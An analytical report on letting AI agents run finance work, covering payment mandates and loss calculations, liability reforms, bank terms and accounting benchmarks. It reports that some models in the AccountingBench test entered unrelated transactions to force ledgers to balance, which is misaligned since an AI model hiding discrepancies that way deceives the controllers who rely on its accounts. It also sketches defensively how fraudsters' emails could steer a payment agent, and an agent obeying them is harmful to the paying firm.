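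The FCA published its examples on 19 October, drawing them from supervision, discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support (*AI in financial services*, 2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which includes a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists their main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove they meet the FCA's expectations. A limit on an agent is therefore more useful to a firm that can show why it chose that figure and whether the agent has stayed within it.

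The FCA also warned firms about relying too much on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Such dependence can weaken a limit that looks sound. A bank that has dismissed its payment clerks and can't pay anyone without its agent will hesitate to switch the agent off, even if the switch works.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervision and enforcement to follow, because the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms. Law firms gain when clients worry about enforcement, but if Rundle and these lawyers are right, executives may have to defend limits they chose without knowing what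 standard the FCA would apply.

The FCA's November statement on agents, which asks firms to understand and control their systems' autonomy, also leaves the figures to them.

### Naming decisions or weighing risks

A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by listing the decisions that need a person, as the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI does. Before deploying an agent, a manager can then check whether a person must take part.

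Any list can treat very different cases alike. If a list included all credit approvals, a bank would need a person to approve a £200 increase in a customer's overdraft limit as well as a £2 million loan to a company. A list can also omit a dangerous action that nobody had automated when the regulator wrote the list.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed a more flexible approach in November 2025. Its draft guidelines, which cover agents, would have firms assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, and then apply controls to match. A bank could let an agent approve the £200 increase on its own but send the £2 million loan to a person. The bank would have to defend its assessment if the supervisor disagreed, much as a British firm must.

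No international standard settles the choice. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Mills counts this among the "initial resources" that international bodies are producing, and says those bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards. A bank with offices in London, Bangkok and Singapore therefore has to set separate limits to satisfy each regulator or apply the strictest limits everywhere.

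### The largest loss a payment agent can cause

Mills expects firms and customers to replace approval at the moment of payment with "pre-authorised, bounded and revocable mandates". Payments companies are already developing spending controls for agents, and records that link a payment to the agent that made it and the consent behind it. But Mills notes that existing payment frameworks assume a person approves the payment.

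This kind of mandate lets a controller calculate how much money she is putting at risk. Suppose the furniture maker buys £50 million of goods a year, or about £200,000 each working day. The controller lets its agent pay only approved suppliers, up to £25,000 at a time and £250,000 a day in total. Her staff check the payments often enough to find a serious fault and stop the agent within three working days.

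Largest loss = daily cap × working days until someone stops the agent

With these figures, the largest loss is £250,000 × 3 = £750,000. The company would lose that much only if the agent spent its whole cap each day on payments the company did not owe, and the company recovered nothing. The table shows what happens if the controller changes one condition at a time.

| Change | Largest loss | Reason |
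|---|---|---|
| None | £750,000 | £250,000 a day for three days |
| Cut the limit per payment to £5,000 | £750,000 | The agent can still reach the daily cap, with 50 payments instead of 10 |
| Cut the daily cap to £100,000 | £300,000 | £100,000 a day for three days |
| Stop the agent within one day | £250,000 | One day at the full cap |
| Look for faults only in a weekly report | £1,250,000 | Five working days at the full cap |
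| Remove the list of known suppliers | £750,000 | The total is the same, but the money could go to anyone |

Managers know the limit per payment best, because companies have long set such limits for their staff. It protects the company against a single large mistake, such as paying £115,200 on an invoice for £11,520. But it doesn't reduce the loss from a repeated mistake when each payment is below the limit.

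The daily cap reduces that loss directly, but the company pays £200,000 on an average day, so a cap of £100,000 would leave about half of the money waiting for a person to approve it.

The supplier list mainly affects how much the company can recover. If the £750,000 went to genuine suppliers and they returned 90 per cent, the company would lose £75,000. A fraudster would return nothing. The controller could also cap payments to any one supplier at £40,000 in any seven days. A fraudster who got one false supplier onto the list could then take no more than that before staff stopped the agent.

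Detection time matters as much as the daily cap, but it is harder to guarantee. Software can enforce a cap, while detection requires that someone with the authority to stop the agent knows about the fault. If a clerk notices the fault on the first day and nobody with that authority reads her message until the third, the detection time is three days.

The possible loss also depends on how the software counts a day. Suppose a fault begins at noon on Tuesday and someone stops the agent three days later, at noon on Friday. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent could spend the full amount four times, on Tuesday afternoon, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday morning, for a total of £1 million. A cap that covers any 24-hour period would keep the loss to £750,000.

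The difference could matter to an auditor. If the company's annual pre-tax profit is £20 million, a £1 million loss reaches the usual 5 per cent materiality threshold and a £750,000 loss does not.

When the controller signs this mandate, she accepts a possible loss of £750,000 and can explain why to the auditor. She set the cap slightly above a normal day's payments and tested how quickly her staff could stop the agent. These reasons don't explain why the agent made any particular payment, but they are a much better answer than saying the vendor had promised the system would run itself.

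### Whether limits abandon full autonomy

Even with so many limits, a company can have full autonomy for payments within them, because nobody approves those payments one by one. If 95 per cent of the furniture maker's 2,000 monthly invoices fall within the mandate, the agent pays 1,900 of them on its own. People deal with the other 100, which will probably take longer than average because they are the difficult ones.

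People would also handle exceptions under BCG's forecast of full autonomy, so the disagreement about paying suppliers is mostly over how many exceptions there should be. There is more disagreement about mortgage refusals, large loans and ledger entries that depend on judgement. A company that wants its whole finance department to run itself would have to give up that goal for now.

The limits can rise, however. After 10,000 payments with very few errors, the controller might raise the limit per payment from £25,000 to £40,000 and record the evidence for doing so. Each increase is then a decision that a person made and can defend. The danger is that she raises the limit because managers are tired of approving payments, even though the agent is no more reliable than before.

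Requiring too much human approval also has drawbacks. Mills warns that without workable arrangements for agents' identity, authority and liability, adoption will stay partial or depend on repeated human intervention, and consumers and the economy will gain less from it.

A more serious problem is that the compromise depends on the people who approve actions outside the system's limits. Mills finds that oversight already becomes harder when people act as approvers. Referring a £60,000 payment to a manager for approval protects the company only if the manager would notice something wrong with it, so the case for this compromise needs evidence that reviewers catch errors.

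### Small permitted actions that add up

Another objection is that an agent can stay within every limit and still do something large that nobody approved. The calculation above assumes that staff find a fault within three days, which is reasonable if the agent wrongly pays out £250,000 a day. They are much less likely to notice a small error.

For example, the agent that pays in full for deliveries that are 4 per cent short overpays by about £8,000 a day without breaking a limit. After 94 working days the loss passes £750,000, the supposed maximum, because that maximum holds only for faults that someone finds quickly.

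The controller can close this gap with a limit on the total. She could have separate software add up the differences between what the company paid and the value of what it received, and stop the agent when the total reaches £50,000 in a quarter. At £8,000 a day, the agent would stop on the seventh working day.

Payments can add up to a problem even when each one is correct. If misleading emails lead the agent to pay every supplier after 10 days instead of 30, a company that buys £50 million of goods and services a year would have about £2.7 million less in the bank than planned. It would still pay only what it owes its suppliers, but it may have to borrow to cover the gap, which nobody in treasury agreed to.

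The daily cap slows this but doesn't prevent it. The agent can pay only £50,000 a day more than usual, so paying out the full £2.7 million would take about 11 weeks. A rule that blocks any payment more than five days before the due date in the supplier's record would prevent most of it, provided the agent can't change the record.

These remedies work only for totals that somebody thought to limit. The controller therefore also has to review all the agent's payments together every few months and ask whether she would have approved the overall result if someone had proposed it at the start.

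## The case for changing who is liable

Limits reduce the loss an agent can cause, but someone still has to bear any losses that remain. Some legal scholars think deciding who should bear them is harder than it needs to be because liability usually depends on finding someone at fault. If the controller, the vendor and the model's developer were all careful, a fault-based rule leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. On this view, full autonomy would be acceptable if each loss fell reliably on someone who can afford to pay it and can help prevent the next one.

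In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), point out that AI has no intentions, so rules that depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind fit it badly. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies behind AI to objective standards of conduct.

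Some financial rules already make firms liable even when they are not at fault. A British bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, however careful the bank was. Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have also had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, usually up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The receiving firm may have done nothing wrong, but it can close the fraudster's account, and sharing the cost gives it a financial reason to look for such accounts.

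### The law as it stands

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* gives the fullest account of English law. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement on unintended harm for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, which published the final version in July 2026. The statement does not bind the courts.

The statement largely rejects the case for new rules, concluding that contract, negligence, product liability and other established doctrines can deal with most harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But it also concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee, according to *AI liability clarified?* (2026). A victim can therefore have a remedy in principle and still recover little, because the company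 she can sue may not be the one that could have prevented the harm.

Replacing staff with AI agents may narrow a firm's liability. When a clerk carelessly harms a customer, her employer has to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. This rule, vicarious liability, applies only when a person has committed a wrong, and an AI system is not a person in English law. Non-delegable duties, which a firm still owes after it hands the work to someone else, may close some of this gap. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final statement covers these duties more fully than the draft did. Still, it would be odd for a bank to owe its customers less because it had replaced its clerks with AI.

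The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made that easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The AI Act is not a substitute because, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, it does not address liability between private parties.

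The revised Product Liability Directive goes further than the abandoned proposal in one respect, by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. From 9 December 2026 it covers software, including AI. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, excluding property and data they use professionally. A customer could have a claim under the directive if a defective agent wiped her family photographs, but she would need to rely on other law if it sent her savings to a stranger. A furniture maker whose agent paid the wrong account would also need to rely on other law.

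The furniture maker's main remedy is a claim under its contract with the vendor, which the vendor probably wrote. Software contracts commonly cap damages, often at a year's fees. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a vendor's standard terms. But judges are often reluctant to help a company that could have negotiated a higher cap or bought insurance.

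### Who bears a £400,000 loss

Suppose a faulty update lets the furniture maker's agent edit the list of approved bank accounts, which it should only be able to read. A fraudster poses as 16 suppliers and sends the agent new bank details for each. Over two days the agent makes 16 payments of £25,000, all within its limits. Nobody recovers the £400,000, and the company still owes its suppliers. The company pays the vendor £60,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's damages at that amount.

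The table assumes that the company can prove the vendor broke the contract. If it can't, it bears the whole £400,000 in the first two rows.

| Rule | Furniture maker | Vendor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a cap, as now | £340,000 | £60,000 | £0 |
| Strict liability for the firm that deploys the agent | £340,000 | £60,000 | £0 |
| Vendor liable in full, with caps banned | £0 | £400,000 | £0 |
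| Compulsory insurance for the deployer, who pays the first £20,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 | £320,000 |
| Legal personality, where the agent alone is liable and holds £50,000 from the vendor | £350,000 | £50,000 | £0 |

Strict liability makes no difference here because the furniture maker is both the deployer and the victim. It matters when an agent harms someone else. If a wealth manager's agent lost £400,000 of a client's savings through an error that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, the client would bear the loss under a negligence rule, but the firm would bear it under strict liability.

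### How each rule would change behaviour

The main advantage of strict liability, which the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), is that it makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even when it takes reasonable care. Under a negligence rule the firm can ignore that harm, so it may do too much of a risky activity. Suppose the wealth manager's agent saves £300,000 a year in salaries but, even with reasonable care, its mistakes cost clients £400,000 a year more than the staff's did. The firm would gain £300,000 a year from using the agent under negligence but lose £100,000 under strict liability, which would lead it to keep its staff or wait for a better agent.

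Deployers can choose the agent, set its limits and switch it off, but only vendors and developers can repair the model. The best reason for making them pay is that one repair protects every customer. But because customers share the model, one fault could also harm them all, and the resulting losses could be very large. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers like the furniture maker, who together pay it £60 million a year. If 10 of them each lose £400,000 in a typical year, the vendor owes £4 million, which it could recover by raising prices about 7 per cent. If one faulty update causes the same loss for all 1,000, it owes £400 million, nearly seven years of fees. It would go bankrupt, and most of its customers would not get their money back.

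Holding vendors fully liable could also make deployers careless. A controller who expects a refund has less reason to keep the £25,000 limit or to ring suppliers about new bank details. A court could reduce the refund if she was careless, but it would then have to judge her conduct, which would bring back the dispute about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

Compulsory insurance deals with the danger that whoever is liable can't pay. Britain chose this approach for self-driving cars in a 2018 Act. The insurer pays people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed. In the furniture maker's case, if the chance of such a loss were 1 per cent a year, an insurer would need to charge about £3,800 a year to cover its £380,000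 share, before its own costs and anything it recovered from the vendor. It could charge less to a company that kept its payment limits in separate software, which would give companies a reason to adopt good controls before anything went wrong.

Insurers first have to estimate that 1 per cent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An insurer who had set the premium using the results from Anthropic's offices would have badly underestimated the losses at the Journal. Models have advanced a lot since that experiment in 2025, but rapid progress also makes past claims a poor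 guide to future ones.

Uncertain law makes insurance even harder to price. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in *AI and the Law* (2025) that legal uncertainty can impede insurance and so stop projects from starting. It added that victims of uninsured harm may go without help or need public money. Like vendors, insurers also face the risk that one fault will cause many claims at once. Governments have sometimes backed insurers in such markets, as Britain has done for terrorism since 1993.

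### An agent that can be sued

The Law Commission's paper ends with what it calls a "potentially radical option", giving some AI systems legal personality. Companies already have it, so they can own money, sign contracts and defend lawsuits without being human. The law could in theory let an AI agent do some of these things. The Commission proposed no reforms, and thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify this one. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission said personality could fill gaps where no person is liable for a harm and might encourage innovation. But the law would need a way to impose sanctions on the AI system.

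An agent held liable for a misdirected payment might not have enough money to compensate the victim. It has only what someone gives it, and a vendor that could escape further liability by setting up a £50,000 fund would have little reason to put in more. Businesses can already limit their liability in a similar way by placing a risky activity in a subsidiary with few assets. A law could require each agent to hold £400,000 or carry insurance, but then the capital or insurance would protect the victim, and legal personality would add little. More capable models don't solve this problem, because the agent would still depend on someone else to fund it.

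Legal personality could also weaken prevention, because the people who set the agent's limits and update its software would no longer bear the loss when they did so badly. It is the least attractive of the four reforms for finance operations.

### American banks and their customers' agents

In late 2026, American banks began to settle by contract who is liable for their customers' AI agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that in October Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were all restricting outside agents. Bank of America said its restriction would last while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. Uncertainty about liability was therefore already limiting autonomy, as supporters of reform would expect.

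Keeping agents out is difficult. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks were finding agents inside accounts because customers had given the agents their passwords, against the banks' terms. In November several banks changed those terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi now treats whatever an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens made similar changes. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that requests through such an agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

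Banks have a reasonable argument. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, so it couldn't tell if an agent told to spend $200 had wrongly spent $2,000. But banks also have a commercial reason to discourage these agents, which could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3 per cent on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

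The new terms may not fully protect the banks against consumers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* sets out the federal limits on a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. She loses at most $50 if she reports a stolen password within two business days, and usually at most $500 if she reports it later, though her losses may be unlimited if she waits more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the transfer. Federal law doesn't let her sign these rights away. If a criminal hijacks her agent, she has a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised, whatever the bank's terms say. Her argument is weaker if the agent misunderstood her, because a transfer by someone she gave her password to generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

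A business has much less protection. The federal limits do not apply to business accounts, and Wells Fargo's business customers agree to be bound by any transfer the bank has verified under its security procedure, even one they did not authorise. If the furniture maker banked there and its agent logged in with the correct password, the company would probably bear the £400,000 loss.

Regulators have started to examine the consumer terms. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described the issue as whether lenders are treating customers unfairly. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported a state inquiry. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

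By Calabresi's test, the clause on hacking is hard to defend. The company that runs the agent can secure it, and the bank can stop an unusual payment, while the customer can do little except stop using the agent and is the least able to absorb the loss. But the company is not a party to the customer's agreement with the bank, so rewriting that agreement alone cannot make the company bear the loss.

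### Paying without explaining

The main objection to all these reforms is that compensation does not replace a person who can explain what happened and whom a regulator can punish or bar from the industry. A firm with good insurance could pay every claim without learning why its agent failed. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. A family that lost a house because a bank's agent wrongly refused them a mortgage may struggle to prove what the refusal cost them, and may care more about why it happened than about compensation.

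Supporters of reform can reply that the law can make firms explain failures as well as pay for them. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is still bringing into force, makes it an offence for the company behind a self-driving car to withhold safety information from the regulator. It also provides for inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame. Similar inspectors could investigate failures of financial agents.

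This reply works only if lawmakers impose a separate duty to explain, because strict liability could make explanations scarcer. Under a negligence rule, a firm can avoid paying by showing that it took care, so it has a reason to keep test results and records of what the agent did. Under strict liability, those records don't give it a defence against the victim's claim. They may help it recover money from its vendor, but if the contract caps that recovery at £60,000, the firm won't spend much to keep them.

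A regulator can fine a bank or withdraw its authorisation, but shareholders pay the fine, and closing the bank hurts customers and staff who did nothing wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the regulator can also penalise the executive herself. The FCA's rules forbid insurance against its fines, so she can't pass the fine to an insurer as a company can with the loss from a misdirected payment.

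A country can make a bank strictly liable to its customers and still require the executive in charge of payments to show the regulator that she took reasonable steps. Action against her would then no longer be the only possible response to a loss, and the regulator would have less reason to blame her for an accident she could not have prevented.

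## Whether agents are reliable enough to work unattended

A finance chief can reasonably answer for a system, as she does for her clerks, if she knows how often it makes mistakes and the mistakes are few or small. Supporters of delegation assume agents are reliable enough for this, or soon will be. Opponents doubt she can know an agent's error rate.

Most tests of agents report average accuracy. For a company's accounts, it matters more whether an agent gets the same task right every time and how large its worst mistakes are.

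### Scores on accounting tasks

The best current agents meet about 70 per cent of the requirements on hard accounting tasks. This figure comes from APEX-Accounting, a test built by Mercor, which recruits experts to train and evaluate AI models, and the finance software company Ramp. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 with 70.4. The margins of error are nearly five points, so the three are effectively tied.

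Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* tests agents on tasks that are each set in a fictional company at the end of a month. The agent gets a short request that doesn't specify files or a method, so it has to find its own evidence among spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software. A typical task requires seven or eight files. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks and a list of requirements for each answer. Another AI model marks the answers, and agrees with expert markers 97 per cent of the time.

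A score of 71.5 per cent reflects the share of requirements the agent met, not the share of tasks it completed. If a reconciliation has 14 requirements and the agent meets 10 of them, it scores 71 per cent, but an accountant still has to find and fix the other four. Mercor reports that even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks at the first attempt.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed figures on full completion. It tested nine models eight times each on 160 tasks. Fable 5 had the best average score, 56.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent model, but it completed only 2.6 per cent of the tasks correctly in all eight runs, and 17.9 per cent at least once. It therefore succeeded in some runs but not others on about 15 per cent of the tasks, and never got 82 per cent fully right.

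These error rates come from unusually hard tasks. Benchek and colleagues began with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept only the hardest groups. An agent could fail most of this test and still handle most of the furniture maker's invoices. But people can do these tasks. When independent accountants redid 20 of them from scratch, their answers matched the official ones on 19.

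The test has also changed since July. It now has 100 tasks, and Mercor averages four runs instead of three, so better models may not explain the whole rise from 56 to 71 per cent.

An agent's score can also depend on how much its owner spends on each task. In July, Fable 5 scored 11.8 per cent with a budget of $1 a task and 55.2 per cent with $50. A company that cut its agent's budget could raise the error rate without changing anything else, so the controller needs to know the budget as well as the model.

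Other tests have produced similar results. DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, asks models 101 separate questions about work such as classifying transactions and reconciling bank statements. Its CFO, Woosung Chun, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led one round with 79.2 per cent, while the much older GPT-4 scored 39.8 per cent. In a later round, described in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, no model scored above 85 per cent.

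*FinBalance* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which a model must produce a company's balance sheet from a bundle of source documents. The best model got the whole balance sheet exactly right 46 per cent of the time. For banks, the nearest equivalent on Mercor's site is τ³-Banking, which tests customer support tasks such as resolving disputes. The best model scores 59.8 per cent on it.

### Books that balance and are still wrong

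Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the three best models in July. Reasoning errors caused 59 to 79 per cent of the failures, depending on the model, and none came from misusing the software. Often the model found the right documents and calculated the right figures, then applied the wrong rule.

One task involved a small law firm that sometimes pays costs for clients and recovers them later. The agent had to check whether the firm had recorded these costs correctly. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found a zero balance in both the cost ledger and the main accounts. It corrected the labels on $2,950 of transactions and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment.

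But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense rather than as an asset to recover. The two balances agreed because the money was missing from both. The agent had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees, and it treated the zero balance as proof that nothing was wrong.

This is the same kind of mistake as recording a repair to an industrial saw as an improvement. A three-way match would not catch it, because the firm did owe the lawyers the money.

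Better software around the model may not help much with these errors. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models in a system designed to resemble Ramp's own, which blocked repeated actions and let the model assign work to other agents. The average score rose by only 1.2 points.

### How errors build up

Suppose the furniture maker's agent takes ten steps to process an invoice, from reading the supplier's name to booking the payment, and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent would get all ten steps right about 90.4 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of ten). Of 2,000 invoices a month, about 191 would contain at least one mistake.

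Real errors are probably not independent. If they cluster on a few difficult invoices, fewer invoices go wrong. In the extreme case, the agent fails at every step on one invoice in 100 and processes the other 99 without error.

Closing the books is harder than paying invoices in one respect, because each month starts from the previous month's balances. An agent that makes a mistake in January starts February with wrong figures, and its accuracy may then fall below 99 per cent.

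Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, observed this in 2025 with a test called AccountingBench. They gave models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of human accountants.

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountants' figures. Later in the year, the differences exceeded 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, then had trouble correcting them and eventually stopped trying.

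Penrose also found that when the ledger and the bank statement disagreed, some models entered transactions unrelated to the difference to make the totals match. For a controller, this is worse than a reconciliation that doesn't balance, because she gets no warning that something is wrong.

Those models are well over a year old, and current ones would very likely do better. But higher scores on the newer tests don't show that the problem is gone. APEX-Accounting follows each company's books only to a single month-end. The models in DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* carried nothing forward from one question to the next, so an early mistake couldn't affect later answers.

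### What a matching check can fix

A check after each step can greatly reduce uncorrected errors. Suppose separate software catches 90 per cent of the agent's mistakes, and someone corrects them before the next step. The uncorrected error rate at each step then falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and about 99 per cent of invoices are correct.

The result depends on which errors the software can detect. It can compare an amount with a purchase order, but it may be unable to detect a cost recorded in the wrong account. The table shows what happens if the check can't detect half of the agent's errors.

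| Check after each step | Invoices fully correct | Invoices a month with an error left in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 191 |
| Catches 90% of all errors | 99.0% | 20 |
| Catches 99% of all errors | 99.9% | 2 |
| Catches 90% of amount errors and no classification errors | 94.6% | 107 |
| Catches 99% of amount errors and no classification errors | 95.1% | 99 |

Improving the check from 90 to 99 per cent removes nearly all of the remaining mistakes if it can detect every kind of error. But if half the errors are of kinds it can't detect, the same improvement makes almost no difference, and the controller would do better to add a different check or have an accountant classify the doubtful costs.

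Corrections also take time. A check that catches 90 per cent of all errors would allow about 170 more invoices a month to come out right, but people have to make the corrections if the agent can't fix its own mistakes. That is more than the 100 difficult invoices the furniture maker's staff already expected to handle.

Fixed rules can sometimes do all of the checking better than an agent. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a year of accounts and tax filings for fictional Brazilian companies, planted errors in them, and tested whether programs and agents could find the errors. They scored the results in money, charging an amount derived from the fines and taxes in Brazilian law for each missed error and 250 reais of professional time for each false alarm.

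With clean scans, the strongest set of fixed rules cost R$108 per company on average, and the best agent cost R$5,699. With poor scans, the rules cost R$4,937 and the agent R$5,986. The rules lost most of their advantage because they could not read the poorly scanned documents properly.

In a later round, Theodoro and Theodoro added an agent to the rules. The agent found 9 more real errors but raised 123 false alarms. They got better results when they used the same AI model only to transcribe the scanned pages and left the checking to the rules. This approach cost less than combining the agent with the rules for 54 of the 60 companies, and the same for the other six.

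Rules can also fail in ways that seem absurd to a person. When some delivery stamps gave the month as a word instead of a number, the rules missed all 15 errors that depended on those dates, while an agent found them all. A programmer could fix the rules quickly, but only after someone noticed the problem.

Theodoro and Theodoro describe their results as exploratory. The leading agent in the first comparison ran on a lightweight model, GLM Flash, and a stronger model might narrow the gap, but fixed rules would still be easier to explain to an auditor.

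### Accountants who work with AI

The best field evidence on AI in accounting is about people who use it as an assistant. For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company that sells AI bookkeeping software. They also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

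Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. According to a calculation in a blog post that quotes the working paper, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), this cut the average close from about 21.6 days to 14.1. Accountants using AI also supported 55 per cent more clients a week and spent less of their time entering data.

The evidence on quality is weaker. AI users spread their transactions over 12 per cent more ledger accounts, which makes the records more detailed but doesn't prove that each entry is in the right account. In a small pilot experiment, participants randomly assigned AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it.

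The experiment matters because the firms in the field data chose whether to use AI. Well-run firms may have adopted it earlier and might have closed their books sooner even without it.

Even if AI caused the whole improvement, accountants could reject its suggestions, so the study can't show how accurate the records would have been without them. More experienced accountants used the AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which are estimates of costs that belong to the month but whose bills haven't arrived. They were also more likely to step in when the software reported low confidence.

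Accountants did not always provide that protection. MIT Sloan reports that they tended to follow the AI's suggestions even on uncertain transactions, so some of the results may be close to what the software would have produced alone. Reviewers might be able to do better, but the study gives no reason to assume they will.

An unattended agent has to decide when a case is too uncertain to handle. Ren and colleagues report that the confidence that trading agents express is a poor guide to how often they are right. If accounting agents have the same weakness, a rule such as "refer anything below 90 per cent confidence to a person" will let through many errors that the agent was sure about. A rule based on the amount or the supplier avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the agent's confidence.

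### Results outside the laboratory

Results from companies that let agents post entries or pay suppliers without review would be better evidence than any test, but the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that few firms do this yet. Vendors also tend to publicise speed and scale, while a controller considering buying an agent needs to know how often it is wrong.

Some earlier companies that promised automatic bookkeeping have closed. Public Accountant describes Bench, an American firm that raised $100 million, attracted nearly 40,000 customers and suddenly closed its platform in December 2024. ScaleFactor, which had also raised $100 million, closed several years before. Forbes alleged that ScaleFactor had hired cheap bookkeepers in the Philippines and pretended that AI did their work. Both companies were founded before today's agents existed, so their failures are not evidence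 about current models, but the allegation against ScaleFactor suggests that customers can mistake a person's work for a machine's.

Agents don't have to be perfect to improve on existing finance departments, which also make expensive mistakes. Trustmi, which sells software for preventing payment errors, analysed $240 billion of companies' payments over a year. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* that $1 in every $48 involved an error that Trustmi stopped. Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half of the affected value. Many of the errors had got past the companies' own approvals and matching checks.

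At that rate, the furniture maker would have errors in about £1 million of its £50 million of purchases each year. Trustmi has a commercial interest in a high figure, and staff or suppliers might have found some of the errors later. But a payment agent should be compared with a department like this one, and if the agent made fewer costly mistakes, the controller would be accountable for fewer of them.

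### Which errors matter for the accounts

An error is material if it could change a reader's decision, and the usual 5 per cent test puts the furniture maker's threshold at £1 million. An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its errors will exceed that threshold.

Suppose the company could choose between several agents, each posting 24,000 entries a year. All the errors affect profit.

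| Pattern of errors | Entries correct | Errors in a year | Net effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 98% | 480 of £100 each | At most £48,000 |
| Rare and large | 99.95% | 12 of £100,000 each | Up to £1.2 million |
| Medium-sized, in random directions | 95% | 1,200 of £1,000 each | Typically about £35,000 |
| Medium-sized, all raising profit | 95% | 1,200 of £1,000 each | £1.2 million |

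The agent with 99.95 per cent accuracy could misstate profit by more than the threshold, while the one with 98 per cent accuracy never would. The last two agents are equally accurate, but one agent's errors mostly cancel out, while the other's all go in the same direction, perhaps because it misapplies a rule about which costs to record as assets.

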